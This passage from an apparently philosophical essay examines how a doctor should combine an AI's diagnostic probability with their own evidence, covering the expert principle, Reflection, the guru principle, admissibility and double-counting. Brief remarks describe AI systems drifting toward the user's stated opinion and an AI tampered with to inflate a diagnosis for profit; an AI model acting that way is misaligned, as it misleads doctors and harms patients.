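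So the expert principle is a special case, and Lindley identified conditions under which the general treatment reduces to it. The principle requires the likelihood ratio of each report to equal the AI's odds divided by the doctor's own. When the AI reports 0.20, or odds of 0.25, that ratio is 0.375 for the doctor at 0.40. A colleague at 0.10, with odds of 1 to 9, would need a ratio of 0.25 ÷ (1/9) = 2.25, and would have to treat the same report as evidence for the disease. This can be sensible. If the colleague is at 0.10 because of a reassuring blood test, and the AI had that test result and still reports 0.20, it has presumably found something worrying elsewhere in the record.

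The case is stranger if the two doctors have the same evidence but judge it differently. Both can satisfy the principle, but only if they disagree about what the AI will report, because each must expect its probability to equal their own on average. Once the AI reports, both adopt the same credence, and at least one of them should be a little surprised.

The general treatment is the more informative of the two, but Roussos thinks real people can't carry it out. In Roussos's example, someone opens a weather app and sees, to their complete surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. To conditionalize on this report, they need a prior credence in the hurricane, a credence that the app would report exactly 30% if a hurricane were coming, and a credence that it would report 30% if one weren't. They need the same for every other number, expert and question, and experts' reports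 may also depend on each other in complicated ways. Even for one disease, an AI that reports whole percentages can give 101 different answers, so the doctor needs 101 likelihoods for ill patients and 101 for healthy ones, and another set for patients who look different.

People also learn from experts about things they have never considered. Roussos gives the example of someone who knows nothing of South African politics and hears that the Democratic Alliance has no future in Johannesburg. This person could not plausibly have had a prior credence in that claim, let alone one about what probability an expert would assign it.

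One reply is that nobody has to do the calculation. A rational person might be disposed to end up with the right credence, much as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts this as a defence of Bayesianism as a theory of rational belief. But it doesn't help a policymaker decide what to do with a scientist's report, because it provides no procedure to follow and no way to check the result.

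Roussos's two other objections to the supra-Bayesian formula seem weaker in the doctor's case. One is that an ignorant person's prior shouldn't affect their final credence. The other is that the expert's number should bear directly on the new credence, whereas the formula uses it only to identify which report was made. Roussos has in mind a near-ideal expert and a recipient who knows almost nothing. But the doctor has examined the patient, and their prior reflects the examination, so it should count unless the AI has already taken the examination into account. And sometimes the expert's number shouldn't be taken at face value, as with the overconfident rain forecaster, whose 1 is best read as 0.8.

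The expert principle is easier to apply because a single formula replaces the long list of likelihoods, but Roussos thinks it still requires too much of people. The person surprised by the hurricane forecast must also revise their other credences, such as whether their parked car is safe, and they can do that only if they already had credences connecting hurricanes with cars. The principle also covers only one kind of report, for no obvious reason, although people also defer to experts on conditional probabilities, likelihood ratios and expected values.

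Roussos's own proposal is to leave the report out of the calculation and treat its content as a direct constraint on the new credence. The model is a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain observations. Jeffrey imagined someone who inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away with credences of 0.70 that it is green, 0.25 that it is blue and 0.05 that it is violet, without being able to state any proposition that they have learned for certain. Jeffrey's rule takes those new credences as given and adjusts the rest to fit. Suppose the doctor thinks this patient has a 30% chance of a complication during surgery if they have the disease and 5% if they don't. At 0.40 for the disease, the doctor's credence in a complication is 0.15. After deferring to the AI's 0.20 it should be

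0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Unlike the expert principle, this is a rule for updating, and the doctor can apply it by hand. But it is correct only if the report leaves the 30% and the 5% unchanged. If the AI reported 0.20 because it noticed that the patient takes a drug that protects against both the disease and the complication, both figures are out of date, and a doctor who sees only the 0.20 cannot tell. Roussos's schema also assumes that the expert deserves deference. It gives a workable method to a doctor who has decided to defer completely, but a doctor who wants to know whether 0.20 or 0.28 is the right probability still needs at least a rough idea of the likelihoods.

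### Whether the expert principle is preemption

The expert principle resembles preemption. Under both, the doctor replaces their earlier credence with the AI's, and whatever reasons they had for the earlier credence no longer count.

The X-ray example with independent errors shows how the expert principle differs from preemption. Suppose the AI reports 0.90 when it finds a fracture and 0.10 when it doesn't. Before looking at the X-ray, the doctor has a credence of 0.90 in a fracture given a report of 0.90, and so satisfies the expert principle. After looking, that conditional credence is about 0.955 if they saw a fracture and 0.794 if they didn't. The doctor no longer satisfies the principle but hasn't made a mistake. A doctor who followed preemption would stay at 0.90 whatever they saw.

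Whether the doctor's reading matters depends on whether the AI's credence screens it off. A screens off B from p when, once A is known, B makes no further difference to the probability of p:

C(p | A and B) = C(p | A).

If the AI had already combined the doctor's reading correctly with its own, its credence would screen off the reading, as it did the test result that both had used. The doctor could then satisfy the principle both before and after looking. A doctor who followed preemption would set the reading aside because the AI is an authority, while a Bayesian doctor would keep it as evidence but judge that it adds nothing once the AI's credence is known.

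That is a judgment about evidence, so more evidence can overturn it. If the doctor learns that a software fault kept the AI from receiving their reading, the reading immediately regains its weight, and the doctor needn't decide that the AI is no longer an authority. Constantin and Grundmann's narrower preemption norm also allows for this, but the norm then seems redundant. Once the doctor has worked out what the AI's credence reflects, conditionalization determines what the doctor's own credence should be, and a further instruction to set reasons aside doesn't change it.

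The Bayesian condition can also hold for some reports and fail for others. A doctor might be ready to adopt any probability the system reports between 0.05 and 0.95, but conclude that something has gone wrong with the system if it reports 0 for a patient with a confirmed diagnosis. The same reasoning covers the patient whose doctor recommends 4,000 pills an hour, so that case doesn't need a special exception to the rule.

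Preemption might still be good practical advice. If people tend to overestimate how much an expert has missed, forbidding all second-guessing could make them more accurate than asking them to try screening off. Whether people do overestimate this is a question for psychology, but even if they do, the excluded reasons would still be relevant to the truth.

### Foreseeing that the expert will go wrong

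*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects and sorts the well-known counterexamples to Reflection. They are about people's own future credences, but most have an obvious counterpart for AI.

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who is sure they will take LSQ tonight should already be 99% confident that they can fly. An AI would be in a similar state if someone had altered it to report 0.99 for a disease whose treatment they sell. It would report 0.99 whether or not the patient had the disease, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the doctor should keep their probability at 0.40.

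In William Talbott's example, the problem is forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that one day you will have forgotten this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Reflection would require you to have a credence of 0.10 now that you are eating spaghetti. Similarly, an AI might be unable to take in all of a long medical record and lose the biopsy result. It would then base its probability on something like the rate of the disease among similar patients, and a doctor who has read the result shouldn't adopt that probability.

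Frank Arntzenius's case is subtler, because the traveller forgets nothing. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path and know it, but you also know that your credence in having come that way will drop to 0.5 when you arrive, because you will no longer trust your memories. An AI that has been told that half the records it receives are invented for testing would have the same difficulty with a real one. Its caution would be reasonable given what it knows, but the doctor, with the patient in the room, would have no reason to share it.

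Briggs proves that Reflection holds for people who are certain that they will update by conditionalization and that what they learn will be true, given some idealizations, such as that they know their own present credences. The LSQ and spaghetti cases violate these conditions. The proof relies on a future self who starts from one's present credences and conditionalizes on new evidence, but an AI doesn't start from the doctor's credences. For the proof to cover the AI, the doctor would have to be certain that the AI's credence is the one the doctor's own credences would support, given everything the doctor knows plus some further true evidence, and hardly any doctor could be certain of that.

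They might come close, and Briggs has a formula for near misses. Let r be the credence that the expert turns out to have. Then one's own credence, given r, should be

r − D,

where D is the amount by which one expects r to exceed what the evidence supports. Suppose the AI reports 0.90. Given that report, the doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI read the right file, in which case 0.90 is correct, and a 20% chance that it read another patient's, in which case the doctor would stay at 0.40. Then

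D = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.10,

and the doctor should be at 0.80. Briggs is clear that this is just a consequence of the laws of probability, useful because it breaks one difficult judgment into several easier ones. It also gives a definite answer to the doctor who wants to give the AI some weight, as long as they can put rough figures on how it might fail.

D can be zero even if the doctor expects errors, because expected overestimates and underestimates may cancel out. This is more likely when the reported probability is moderate than when it is extreme. As Briggs notes, a credence of 0.45 in a difficult scientific hypothesis may well come from good reasoning, while a credence of 1 is more likely to come from overconfidence. So the doctor may have reason to adopt an AI's 0.45 unchanged but adjust its 0.99 downward.

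Briggs thinks one of the supposed counterexamples isn't one. A scientist at a small-town university believes they have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Luc Bovens thought the scientist should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, while Briggs thinks they should lower their credence now. Similarly, suppose a doctor is 90% confident of a rare disease, but knows that in three out of four such cases the AI, with the full record, settles on a probability of 0.10, and in the fourth on 0.95. If the doctor thinks the AI is right to do so, their credence should already be 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.31. Briggs's answer seems correct, because even before seeing any evidence against this diagnosis, the doctor has evidence about how such diagnoses turn out.

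Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection used a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person's credences make acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they will take LSQ. Today they would sell for 1 cent a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly and is valid only if they take the drug. After taking it, they would pay 99 cents to buy the ticket back, for a loss of 98 cents. If they also make an even-money bet of 49 cents that they will take the drug, they lose 49 cents whether or not they take it.

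Briggs replies that not every Dutch book exposes incoherent beliefs, and that this one exposes self-doubt. The person's present credences are coherent, and they include a justified expectation of being unreasonable later. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a generalized version of Reflection without relying on Dutch books, and remarked that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance what the sirens' song would do to him. The betting argument has little force for deference to an AI anyway, because a bookmaker can make money from any two parties who disagree, by buying bets from one and selling them to the other, without either being irrational. The case for satisfying the expert principle has to come from what the doctor knows about the AI.

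### Deferring on one question or on all of them

The principle at the start of this section conditions on a single number, the AI's credence in p. A stronger version conditions on all the AI's credences at once. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) formulates van Fraassen's principle in the stronger way. Your present credence in any proposition about the world, conditional on your having a particular full set of future credences, should equal the credence in that proposition which the set contains. Gallow calls the weaker version local deference and the stronger one global deference. You defer locally if you satisfy the expert principle for every proposition, taken one at a time.

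Global deference implies local deference. If the doctor's credence in the disease would be 0.20 given any full set of AI credences that includes 0.20 for the disease, it must also be 0.20 given only that the AI's credence in the disease is 0.20. Gaifman showed that the converse is false. In a medical version of his example, a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and the AI's credences depend on the true one as follows.

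| True disease | AI's credence in disease 1 | AI's credence in disease 2 | AI's credence in disease 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A doctor who knows this table gives each disease a credence of 1/3. If they learn only that the AI's credence in disease 2 is 1/2, the true disease must be 1 or 2, so their own credence in disease 2 also becomes 1/2. The same match holds for every other proposition about the diseases. For example, the AI's credence in "disease 1 or disease 2" is 1/2 if the true disease is 2 or 3. These cases are equally likely, and the proposition is true only in the first, so the doctor's credence is also 1/2. The doctor therefore defers locally. But if they learn that the AI's credences in the three diseases are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, they can look up the row and be certain of disease 2. The AI has not made this inference from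 its own credences, and its credence in disease 2 is only 1/2.

Robert Stalnaker suspected that this example was a mere loophole, and Gallow's theorems show how small the loophole is. Local and global deference come apart only for what Gallow calls half-cyclic experts. With these, some set of three or more possibilities forms a loop, and in each of them the expert divides its credence equally between the true possibility and the next one round. The person deferring must also regard all the possibilities within each loop as equally likely. For every other expert, whoever defers locally defers globally as well. (Gallow assumes that the possibilities are at most countably infinite in number.)

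Even these cases disappear once an irrelevant coin toss is added. Suppose the AI also has a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads, whichever disease the patient has. Consider the proposition "the patient has disease 1, or has disease 2 and the coin lands heads". The AI's credence in it is 1/4 only if the patient has disease 2. A doctor who learns that the AI's credence is 1/4 can therefore infer disease 2. The proposition then depends only on the coin, so the doctor's credence in it should be 1/2, not the 1/4 that local deference requires. Gallow argues that an unrelated coin can't affect whether an expert deserves deference, so nobody has a good reason to accept the local principle and reject the global one.

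A second argument concerns the expert's evidence. If the patient has disease 2, the AI knows that the disease is 2 or 3. Suppose the doctor also learns that it is 2 or 3. An AI credence of 1/2 in disease 2 would then prove to the doctor that the disease is 2, so the doctor could no longer defer even locally. Gallow says it would be odd to think that an expert deserves deference but would stop deserving it once you learned their evidence.

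Gallow concludes that the two principles are equivalent for all philosophical purposes. But the result applies to people who defer on *every* proposition, which a doctor rarely wants to do. A doctor may satisfy the expert principle for this disease without deferring to the AI on unrelated subjects or on its own reliability. The AI's other credences can then make a large difference to the doctor's probability for the disease. Suppose the patient is an 80-year-old man. The AI gives the disease a probability of 0.20, which the doctor is ready to adopt, but the doctor then notices that it also gives a probability of 0.30 that the patient is pregnant. The doctor will suspect that the AI has read another patient's file, and should go back to a probability near 0.40.

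## What changes when the human knows something the AI does not

A doctor who notices that the AI has read the wrong file has reason to discard its whole report. More often, the doctor knows one extra fact and has no objection to the rest. For example, the patient may mention that their mother and an aunt both had the disease, which is not in the record. The AI's 0.20 may be an excellent estimate given the record, but it is probably no longer right for this patient. The doctor needs a way to use both the 0.20 and the family history.

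### Deferring to information and deferring to judgment

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes database experts, who deserve deference because they have more information, from analyst experts, who deserve it because they are good at judging how one proposition bears on another. For a doctor, a colleague who has just read the patient's lab results is a database expert, even if the two judge evidence equally well. A specialist who has the same information as the doctor but interprets it better is an analyst expert. An AI might be either kind of expert, or both.

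The basic expert principle suits a database expert who has all of the doctor's evidence and more. An analyst expert may lack some of that evidence, so the doctor needs a conditional version of the principle. If E is the doctor's evidence, it is

C(p | E, and the AI's credence in p given E is x) = x.

The doctor adopts the AI's credence in the disease *given* E, which may be very different from the credence it reports. If the AI already has E, the two are the same and the basic principle applies again.

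The conditional principle is easiest to justify if the doctor and the AI started with the same prior credences and both conditionalize. Suppose the doctor has learned E and the AI has learned F. Anyone who has learned both should adopt the shared prior credence in p given E and F. The AI has already conditionalized on F, so its credence in p given E equals that number. If they started with different priors, the doctor needs another reason to accept the AI's conditional credence. The usual reason is that the AI judges how E bears on p better than the doctor would, which makes it an analyst expert.

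Elga uses the word "guru" for an advisor whom one treats in this way. In Elga's example, a weather forecaster with excellent judgment gives rain a probability of 5%, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't adopt 5%, but they shouldn't ignore it either. They should have the credence that the forecaster would have if someone told them about the seeding. If A stands for the forecaster's credences and X for the listener's extra information, then

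C(rain | the forecaster's credences are A) = A(rain | X).

The forecaster's information still matters a great deal. If there is hardly a cloud in the region, the seeding might raise the forecaster's 5% only to 6%, and under heavy cloud it might raise it to 60%. The listener doesn't know which, so knowing about the seeding is not enough to work out the answer. (A similar idea underlies a repair of Reflection that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, discuss, for experts who are unsure of their own expertise: adopt what the expert would think after learning the fact they lack.)

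The guru principle also deals with the forgotten spaghetti dinner. Your future credence of 0.10 will leave out something you know now, and your future credence given that information would be close to 1. Some philosophers wanted to exempt cases where people expect to forget things from Reflection. Elga objects that a future opinion should constrain your present one even then. Likewise, an AI's probability should constrain yours even if the AI has missed one page of a record, since it has read all the others.

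Knowing the time can also be extra information. Elga imagines a passenger who is 50% confident that a train will come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. The passenger has no watch. After 55 minutes they will suspect that the hour has already passed without a train, and their confidence will have dropped to, say, 40%. Foreseeing this drop is no reason to be 40% confident at the start. Their credence at the start should match the credence they will have after 55 minutes *given that exactly 55 minutes have passed*. An AI that reads an undated note with the words "fever since yesterday" is in much the same position. A doctor who knows when the fever started should want the AI's credence given that date.

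David Lewis had already addressed the problem of extra information, with chance as the expert, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He imagines that you are certain a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, even though it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses and copies of it land heads about 90% of the time. Lewis thinks your credence in heads should still be 0.50, because the earlier tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you that afternoon that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 1, although you are still certain that the chance just before noon was 50%. Lewis calls evidence like the earlier tosses admissible and evidence like the witness's report inadmissible.

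Evidence is admissible if the chance screens it off, meaning that the evidence has no further bearing on the outcome once we know the chance. Lewis compares it to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case against a suspect once we know that the suspect fired the gun. The family history is inadmissible relative to the AI's 0.20 because it bears on whether the patient is ill and the 0.20 doesn't take it into account.

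Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he did have a useful rule for chance. Information about what happened before a given time is normally admissible at that time, because the chance already reflects all of history up to then. Admissibility therefore depends on the time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and picks turns by tossing a coin might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. If they go astray, that chance might be only 26% at 11:30. The 26% figure is inadmissible at 11:00 because it contains information about how the first half hour went. Similarly, if the AI produced its 0.20 on Monday, a blood test from Tuesday is extra evidence, however thoroughly the AI read the record.

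But Lewis's rule doesn't carry over to everything that happened before Monday. The chance of heads reflects the state of the coin whether or not anyone has measured it, while an AI's probability reflects only what went into the system, and perhaps not all of that.

### Why a calibrated report can still be the wrong one to adopt

Roussos describes calibrated forecasts as signals of chance. If known chances should guide your credences, you should match such a forecast. This reasoning is sound for someone who can't tell the forecaster's cases apart, but a person with extra evidence often can.

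Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. The AI is perfectly calibrated for this group. The doctor has also run a simple test whose results the AI never received.

| | Patients | Ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Test negative | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

A doctor who has seen the test result should assign a probability of 0.50 or 0.10, depending on the result. The AI's 0.30 was not a mistake, because the AI had not seen the result, but it is no longer the right probability for any patient. Using 0.30 for everyone gives an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Using the test result as well reduces the expected score to 0.17, the average of 0.25 and 0.09.

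The AI's calibration record will look just as good however many patients the doctor examines, because it groups patients by the AI's probability and not by their test results. Finding the problem requires grouping them by information the AI didn't have.

### Adding the family history to the AI's figure

Let the likelihood ratio of the family history be 4. Suppose the AI didn't have the history but had everything else that the doctor knows. Then

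new odds = 1/4 × 4 = 1, and new probability = 1/2 = 0.50.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients to whom the AI gives 0.20, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. If half of the ill patients and an eighth of the healthy ones have a family history, then 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones have it, so the probability of illness for a patient with a family history is 0.5. Of the 800 patients without one, 100 are ill, so their probability drops to 0.125.

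The answer of 0.50 is higher than the AI's 0.20 and also higher than the doctor's 0.40. This looks odd if we think of the two numbers as opposing votes, because the AI seems to be less worried than the doctor. But suppose the doctor's 0.40 already includes the family history. Taking it out again means dividing the odds by 4:

2/3 ÷ 4 = 1/6, which is a probability of about 0.14.

On the evidence they share, then, the doctor's probability would be 0.14, lower than the AI's 0.20, perhaps because the AI used something in the record that the doctor missed. The doctor should therefore raise the 0.40 in response to the AI's report, and compromising at 0.30 would be a move in the wrong direction.

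The calculation that leads to 0.50 uses the doctor's knowledge of the family history but not their earlier estimate of 0.40. The doctor defers completely to the AI's judgment of the record and adds the one piece of evidence it lacked. In this case, preemption is right that the doctor should set aside their earlier estimate, and the total evidence view is right that they should still use their own evidence. The result is also a counterexample to the second premise of the track-record argument, that anyone who departs from an authority's judgment will do worse than the authority. For the 1,000 patients, always using 0.20 has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and adding the family history improves it to about 0.14. The doctor can make this improvement without being a better judge of the disease than the AI.

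The likelihood ratio has to be the right one, though. A medical textbook may report that a family history is four times as common among ill people as among healthy people. The doctor needs to know how much more common it is among ill patients *whose records look like this one*. Suppose the record shows that the patient has been having yearly scans, which clinics offer mainly to people with affected relatives. An AI trained on many such records will already have raised its probability because of the scans. If 90% of the ill patients who get yearly scans have a family history, and 60% of the healthy ones do, the remaining ratio is only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Then

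new odds = 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375, and new probability = 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.27.

If the family history is in the record and the AI has already weighed it properly, the remaining ratio is 1 and the doctor should stay at 0.20.

| How much of the history the AI's 0.20 reflects | Remaining likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Result of multiplying the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
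| Part | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| All | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the second and third rows, the doctor who multiplies by 4 double-counts, because some of the evidence has already affected the AI's report. The mistake is hardest to notice in the middle row, because the AI never received the family history and a doctor who checked would find no mention of it. Evidence missing from the record can still partly affect the AI's probability through other facts correlated with it.

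Double-counting can also compound. Suppose a doctor mentions the history to an AI that already has it, and the AI multiplies its odds by 4 as if the history were new evidence. Its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A second reminder would raise it to 0.80 and a third to 0.94, although nobody has learned anything about the patient.

A doctor who double-counts the history and reports 0.50 when 0.20 is correct adds 0.30², or 0.09, to their expected Brier score. Leaving the history out and staying at 0.20 when 0.50 is correct adds the same amount. The risk of double-counting is therefore not a good enough reason to leave the history out.

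Sometimes the extra knowledge is about the clinic and not about the patient. Suppose the AI learned from hospitals where 10% of such patients have the disease, and the doctor works at a clinic where 25% do. The AI's report of 0.20 combines prior odds of 1/9 with what it made of the record, which must have contributed a factor of 1/4 ÷ 1/9 = 2.25. The doctor can keep that factor and replace the prior:

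new odds = 1/3 × 2.25 = 0.75, and new probability = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43.

Here the doctor treats the AI purely as an analyst, relying on it to interpret the findings but not to estimate how common the disease is. The method works only if the findings are equally common among ill patients in both places, and likewise among healthy patients.

### The amateur detective

Family history is an easy case because researchers have measured how strongly it predicts many diseases. Other evidence is much harder to interpret, as in a murder inquiry described in the literature on epistemic authority. The chief inspector announces that suspect A is probably guilty but can't reveal the reasons during the investigation. An amateur detective, who has only read the newspapers, finds something that the police certainly don't have and that seems to incriminate suspect B.

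According to the guru principle, the amateur should believe what the inspector would believe after hearing of the find. The objection is that the amateur can't know what that is, because something that seems to point to B might point to A when combined with what is in the police file.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that either A or B committed the crime, and the inspector's credence in A's guilt is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The amateur discovers that B's car was parked near the scene. Taken alone, this is six times as probable if B is guilty as if A is, so the amateur divides the odds by 6 and arrives at 0.40. But the police know that A had borrowed B's car that evening. Given that fact, the car's presence is, say, five times as probable if A is guilty as if B is, so the odds should be 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. The amateur would have done much better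 to stay at 0.80.

One conclusion drawn from such cases is that extra evidence justifies departing from an authority's view only if you can judge that evidence as competently as the authority would. That demands too much. The amateur doesn't know what is in the file, but can have a credence about it. If they think there is a 70% chance that the car means what it seems to mean, and a 30% chance that something in the file reverses it, they should be at

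0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57.

With these two possibilities, they should stay at exactly 0.80 only if the chance that the car means what it seems to mean is about 28%. Uncertainty about what a piece of evidence shows is normally a reason to move less rather than not at all. The objection succeeds against someone who has no idea how the find fits with the rest of the evidence, and it is a good warning to amateurs, who may well overestimate how much they understand.

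Grundmann holds that experts have typically considered what a layperson knows. This is more plausible for a chief inspector with a large staff than for an AI that receives only a written record. A doctor who has spent ten minutes talking to a patient has nearly always noticed something that isn't in the record.

### Giving the AI the evidence and asking again

The obvious thing for the amateur to do is tell the police about the car and wait for the inspector's revised opinion. Doctors can often do the same with an AI, as Lange recommends. The big advantage over multiplying the odds by hand is that the doctor doesn't have to supply a likelihood ratio. The AI can compare the family history with the yearly scans and everything else in the record. If it is a good analyst, its new figure is the conditional credence that the guru principle requires. The doctor can also ask in advance what the probability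 would be if the patient's mother had had the disease. Roussos's schema for deference can take such a conditional probability as a report.

The size of the change also shows how much of the history the AI treated as new. If the AI goes from 0.20 to 0.50, it has treated the history as new evidence with a ratio of 4. If it goes to 0.27, it has treated most of the history as information it had already used. If it stays at 0.20, it may have used the history the first time, or it may be unable to use it. To find out which, the doctor can run the case twice from the start, once with a family history and once with a statement that there is none. A system that gives 0.20 both times isn't using the history.

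If the doctor tells the AI the one alarming thing the patient said and leaves out three reassuring ones, the new figure will be too high, however well the AI judges what it receives. The doctor should also send the evidence rather than their own probability of 0.40. That number rests partly on facts the AI already has, so the AI may count those facts twice, and some systems drift towards whatever opinion the user expresses.

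Some evidence is hard to put into words. An experienced doctor may see that a patient looks ill without being able to say why. If the doctor types "looks unwell", the AI gets only part of this evidence, because it can't tell how often this doctor has that impression or how reliable it is.

The doctor can still use the impression if they have kept a record of past impressions and outcomes. Suppose that among patients to whom the AI gave about 0.20, the doctor had the impression for 40% of those who turned out to be ill and 20% of those who turned out to be healthy. The likelihood ratio is 2, which takes the odds from 1/4 to 1/2 and the probability from 0.20 to 0.33. Neither the doctor nor the AI has to know what the impression is based on. It can even be partly a reaction to something in the patient's medical record, such as weight, because the doctor is comparing only patients with the same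 AI figure, so the ratio measures what the impression adds to that figure. Few doctors keep such records, and a doctor who guesses the ratio may count the same evidence twice.

The other remaining problem is that the AI may weigh the new evidence badly. Suppose it is told about the family history and jumps from 0.20 to 0.95. Its odds have gone from 1/4 to 19, so it has treated the history as having a likelihood ratio of 76. If published studies put the ratio near 4, the doctor has some reason to prefer their own 0.50. Accepting the AI's first answer but rejecting its second can be reasonable, because a system might have a long record of success with standard entries in a medical file and none with remarks that a doctor types in afterwards.

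But the amateur detective's problem arises here too. The AI might have seen findings in the record that are typical of an inherited form of the disease. If so, the history could be far stronger evidence for this patient than for most. The doctor can ask which findings most affected the AI's probability and check whether they are in the record. If the AI cites none, or cites some that aren't there, 0.50 is the safer figure.

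### Who decides whether the evidence is shared

All these calculations depend on how much of the doctor's evidence the AI's figure already reflects, and usually nobody involved knows this. The developer knows which kinds of data the system accepts, the hospital can check what it sent for this patient, and the doctor knows what the patient said. Even combining this knowledge may not settle the question, because a system can receive a fact and not use it, or get much of the same information from other facts. The doctor can ask the AI whether it took the family history into account, but its answer may be wrong even when its probabilities are good.

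Under Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption, the doctor assumes by default that the AI considered the doctor's evidence. A doctor could instead treat anything they haven't seen in the record as new evidence. Neither default is reasonable as a general policy, because ignoring evidence the AI lacked can do as much harm as counting evidence twice, and which mistake is more likely depends on the circumstances. The doctor therefore has to form a credence about what evidence the AI used.

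The AI's report is itself a clue. Suppose the doctor initially thinks it equally likely that the AI did and didn't use the family history. For patients like this one, it would report about 0.20 in one case in ten if it used the history, and in three cases in ten if it didn't, since leaving the history out tends to produce lower figures. After seeing 0.20, the doctor should think there is only a 25% chance that the AI used it. Their credence in the disease should then be

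0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.425.

A surprisingly low figure is therefore some evidence that the AI has missed something. This evidence is weak if the AI often notices things the doctor doesn't, because that would explain the low figure equally well.

A hospital with enough patients doesn't need to know what information the AI used. It can take the patients with a family history to whom the AI gave about 0.20 and count how many turned out to be ill. Out of 200 such patients, it should expect about 100 to be ill if the AI's figure reflects none of the history, 55 if it reflects part of it as in the example, and 40 if it reflects all of it. These numbers are easy to tell apart, and the observed frequency is the probability the doctor needs. With ten patients, the expected numbers are five, three and two, and chance could easily produce any of them in all three situations. The hospital would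 also have to start counting again whenever the developer replaced the system, because the new version might use the history differently.

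## Trusting an AI's probabilities without copying them

A doctor who doesn't know exactly how to correct an AI's probability of 0.20 may still be confident that the AI's probabilities are better than their own. Dorst and colleagues define a kind of trust that fits this situation, because it doesn't require the doctor to adopt each probability the AI reports. They developed it to deal with experts who doubt their own expertise, which the expert principle can't handle.

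### Experts who doubt themselves

Suppose a hospital has two AI systems, A and B. One of them is the better judge of its patients, and the doctor wants to defer to that one without knowing which it is. Call the better system, whichever it is, the expert. The systems don't know which of them is better either. A has a credence of 0.70 that A is better, and B has a credence of 0.40 that A is better. The expert is therefore modest, meaning that it isn't certain that its own credences are the ones to defer to. (The numbers come from an example in Dorst and colleagues with two possibilities, a and b.)

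| Better system | Expert's credence that A is better | What Reflection requires, given that credence | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the doctor learns that the expert's credence is 0.70, they can infer that the expert is A, since B's credence is 0.40. They should then be certain that A is better, but Reflection requires a credence of only 0.70.

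The same conflict arises with any other numbers. A modest expert is less than certain that its own credences are the expert's credences. But given that the expert has those credences, the doctor must be certain that it has them. So nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open the possibility that the expert is modest. This is a serious defect in a theory of deference, because an AI certain of being the best available judge would usually be overconfident.

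Several philosophers have replaced Reflection with a principle called New Reflection. For any set of credences r that the expert might have, and any proposition q,

C(q | the expert's credences are r) = r(q | the expert's credences are r).

The doctor adopts the credence the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This applies the idea behind the guru principle to a case where the information the expert lacks is its own status. It gives the right answers for the two systems. If A learned that it was the expert, it would be certain that A is better, and the doctor should be certain too.

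Dorst and colleagues agree that deference requires New Reflection but deny that it is enough. In a modified version of the example, A and B each have a credence of 0.80 that the other is better. A doctor whose credence is 0.50 that A is better satisfies New Reflection, because either system would reach the right answer if it learned that it was the expert. But neither has learned this, so the expert's actual credence always favours the wrong system. If the doctor lets the expert place an even-money bet of $1 on which system is better, the doctor is sure to lose the dollar, whereas a doctor who chose the bet without the expert would expect to break even.

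The rule that one's credence should equal one's expectation of the expert's credence doesn't exclude this anti-expert either, since 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that the example is purely formal and that some kinds of expert, perhaps including objective chance, could never behave this way. But other sources of opinion could, and a definition of deference should exclude them.

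### Total Trust

One proposal defines deference in terms of decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. Your values still determine which outcomes are good.

In the original example, the expert's credence that A is better is 0.70 when A is better and 0.40 when it isn't, and the doctor's is 0.50. Someone offers a bet that pays 1 if A is better. At a price between 0.40 and 0.70, the expert accepts only if A is better, so it never loses. At 0.45, letting the expert choose gains the doctor 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 on average, compared with 0.05 if the doctor chooses and always accepts. The doctor and the expert both accept at prices below 0.40 and both refuse at prices above 0.70. The doctor therefore never does worse by letting the expert choose, even though the doctor can't satisfy Reflection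 and expects the expert's credence to be 0.55, not 0.50.

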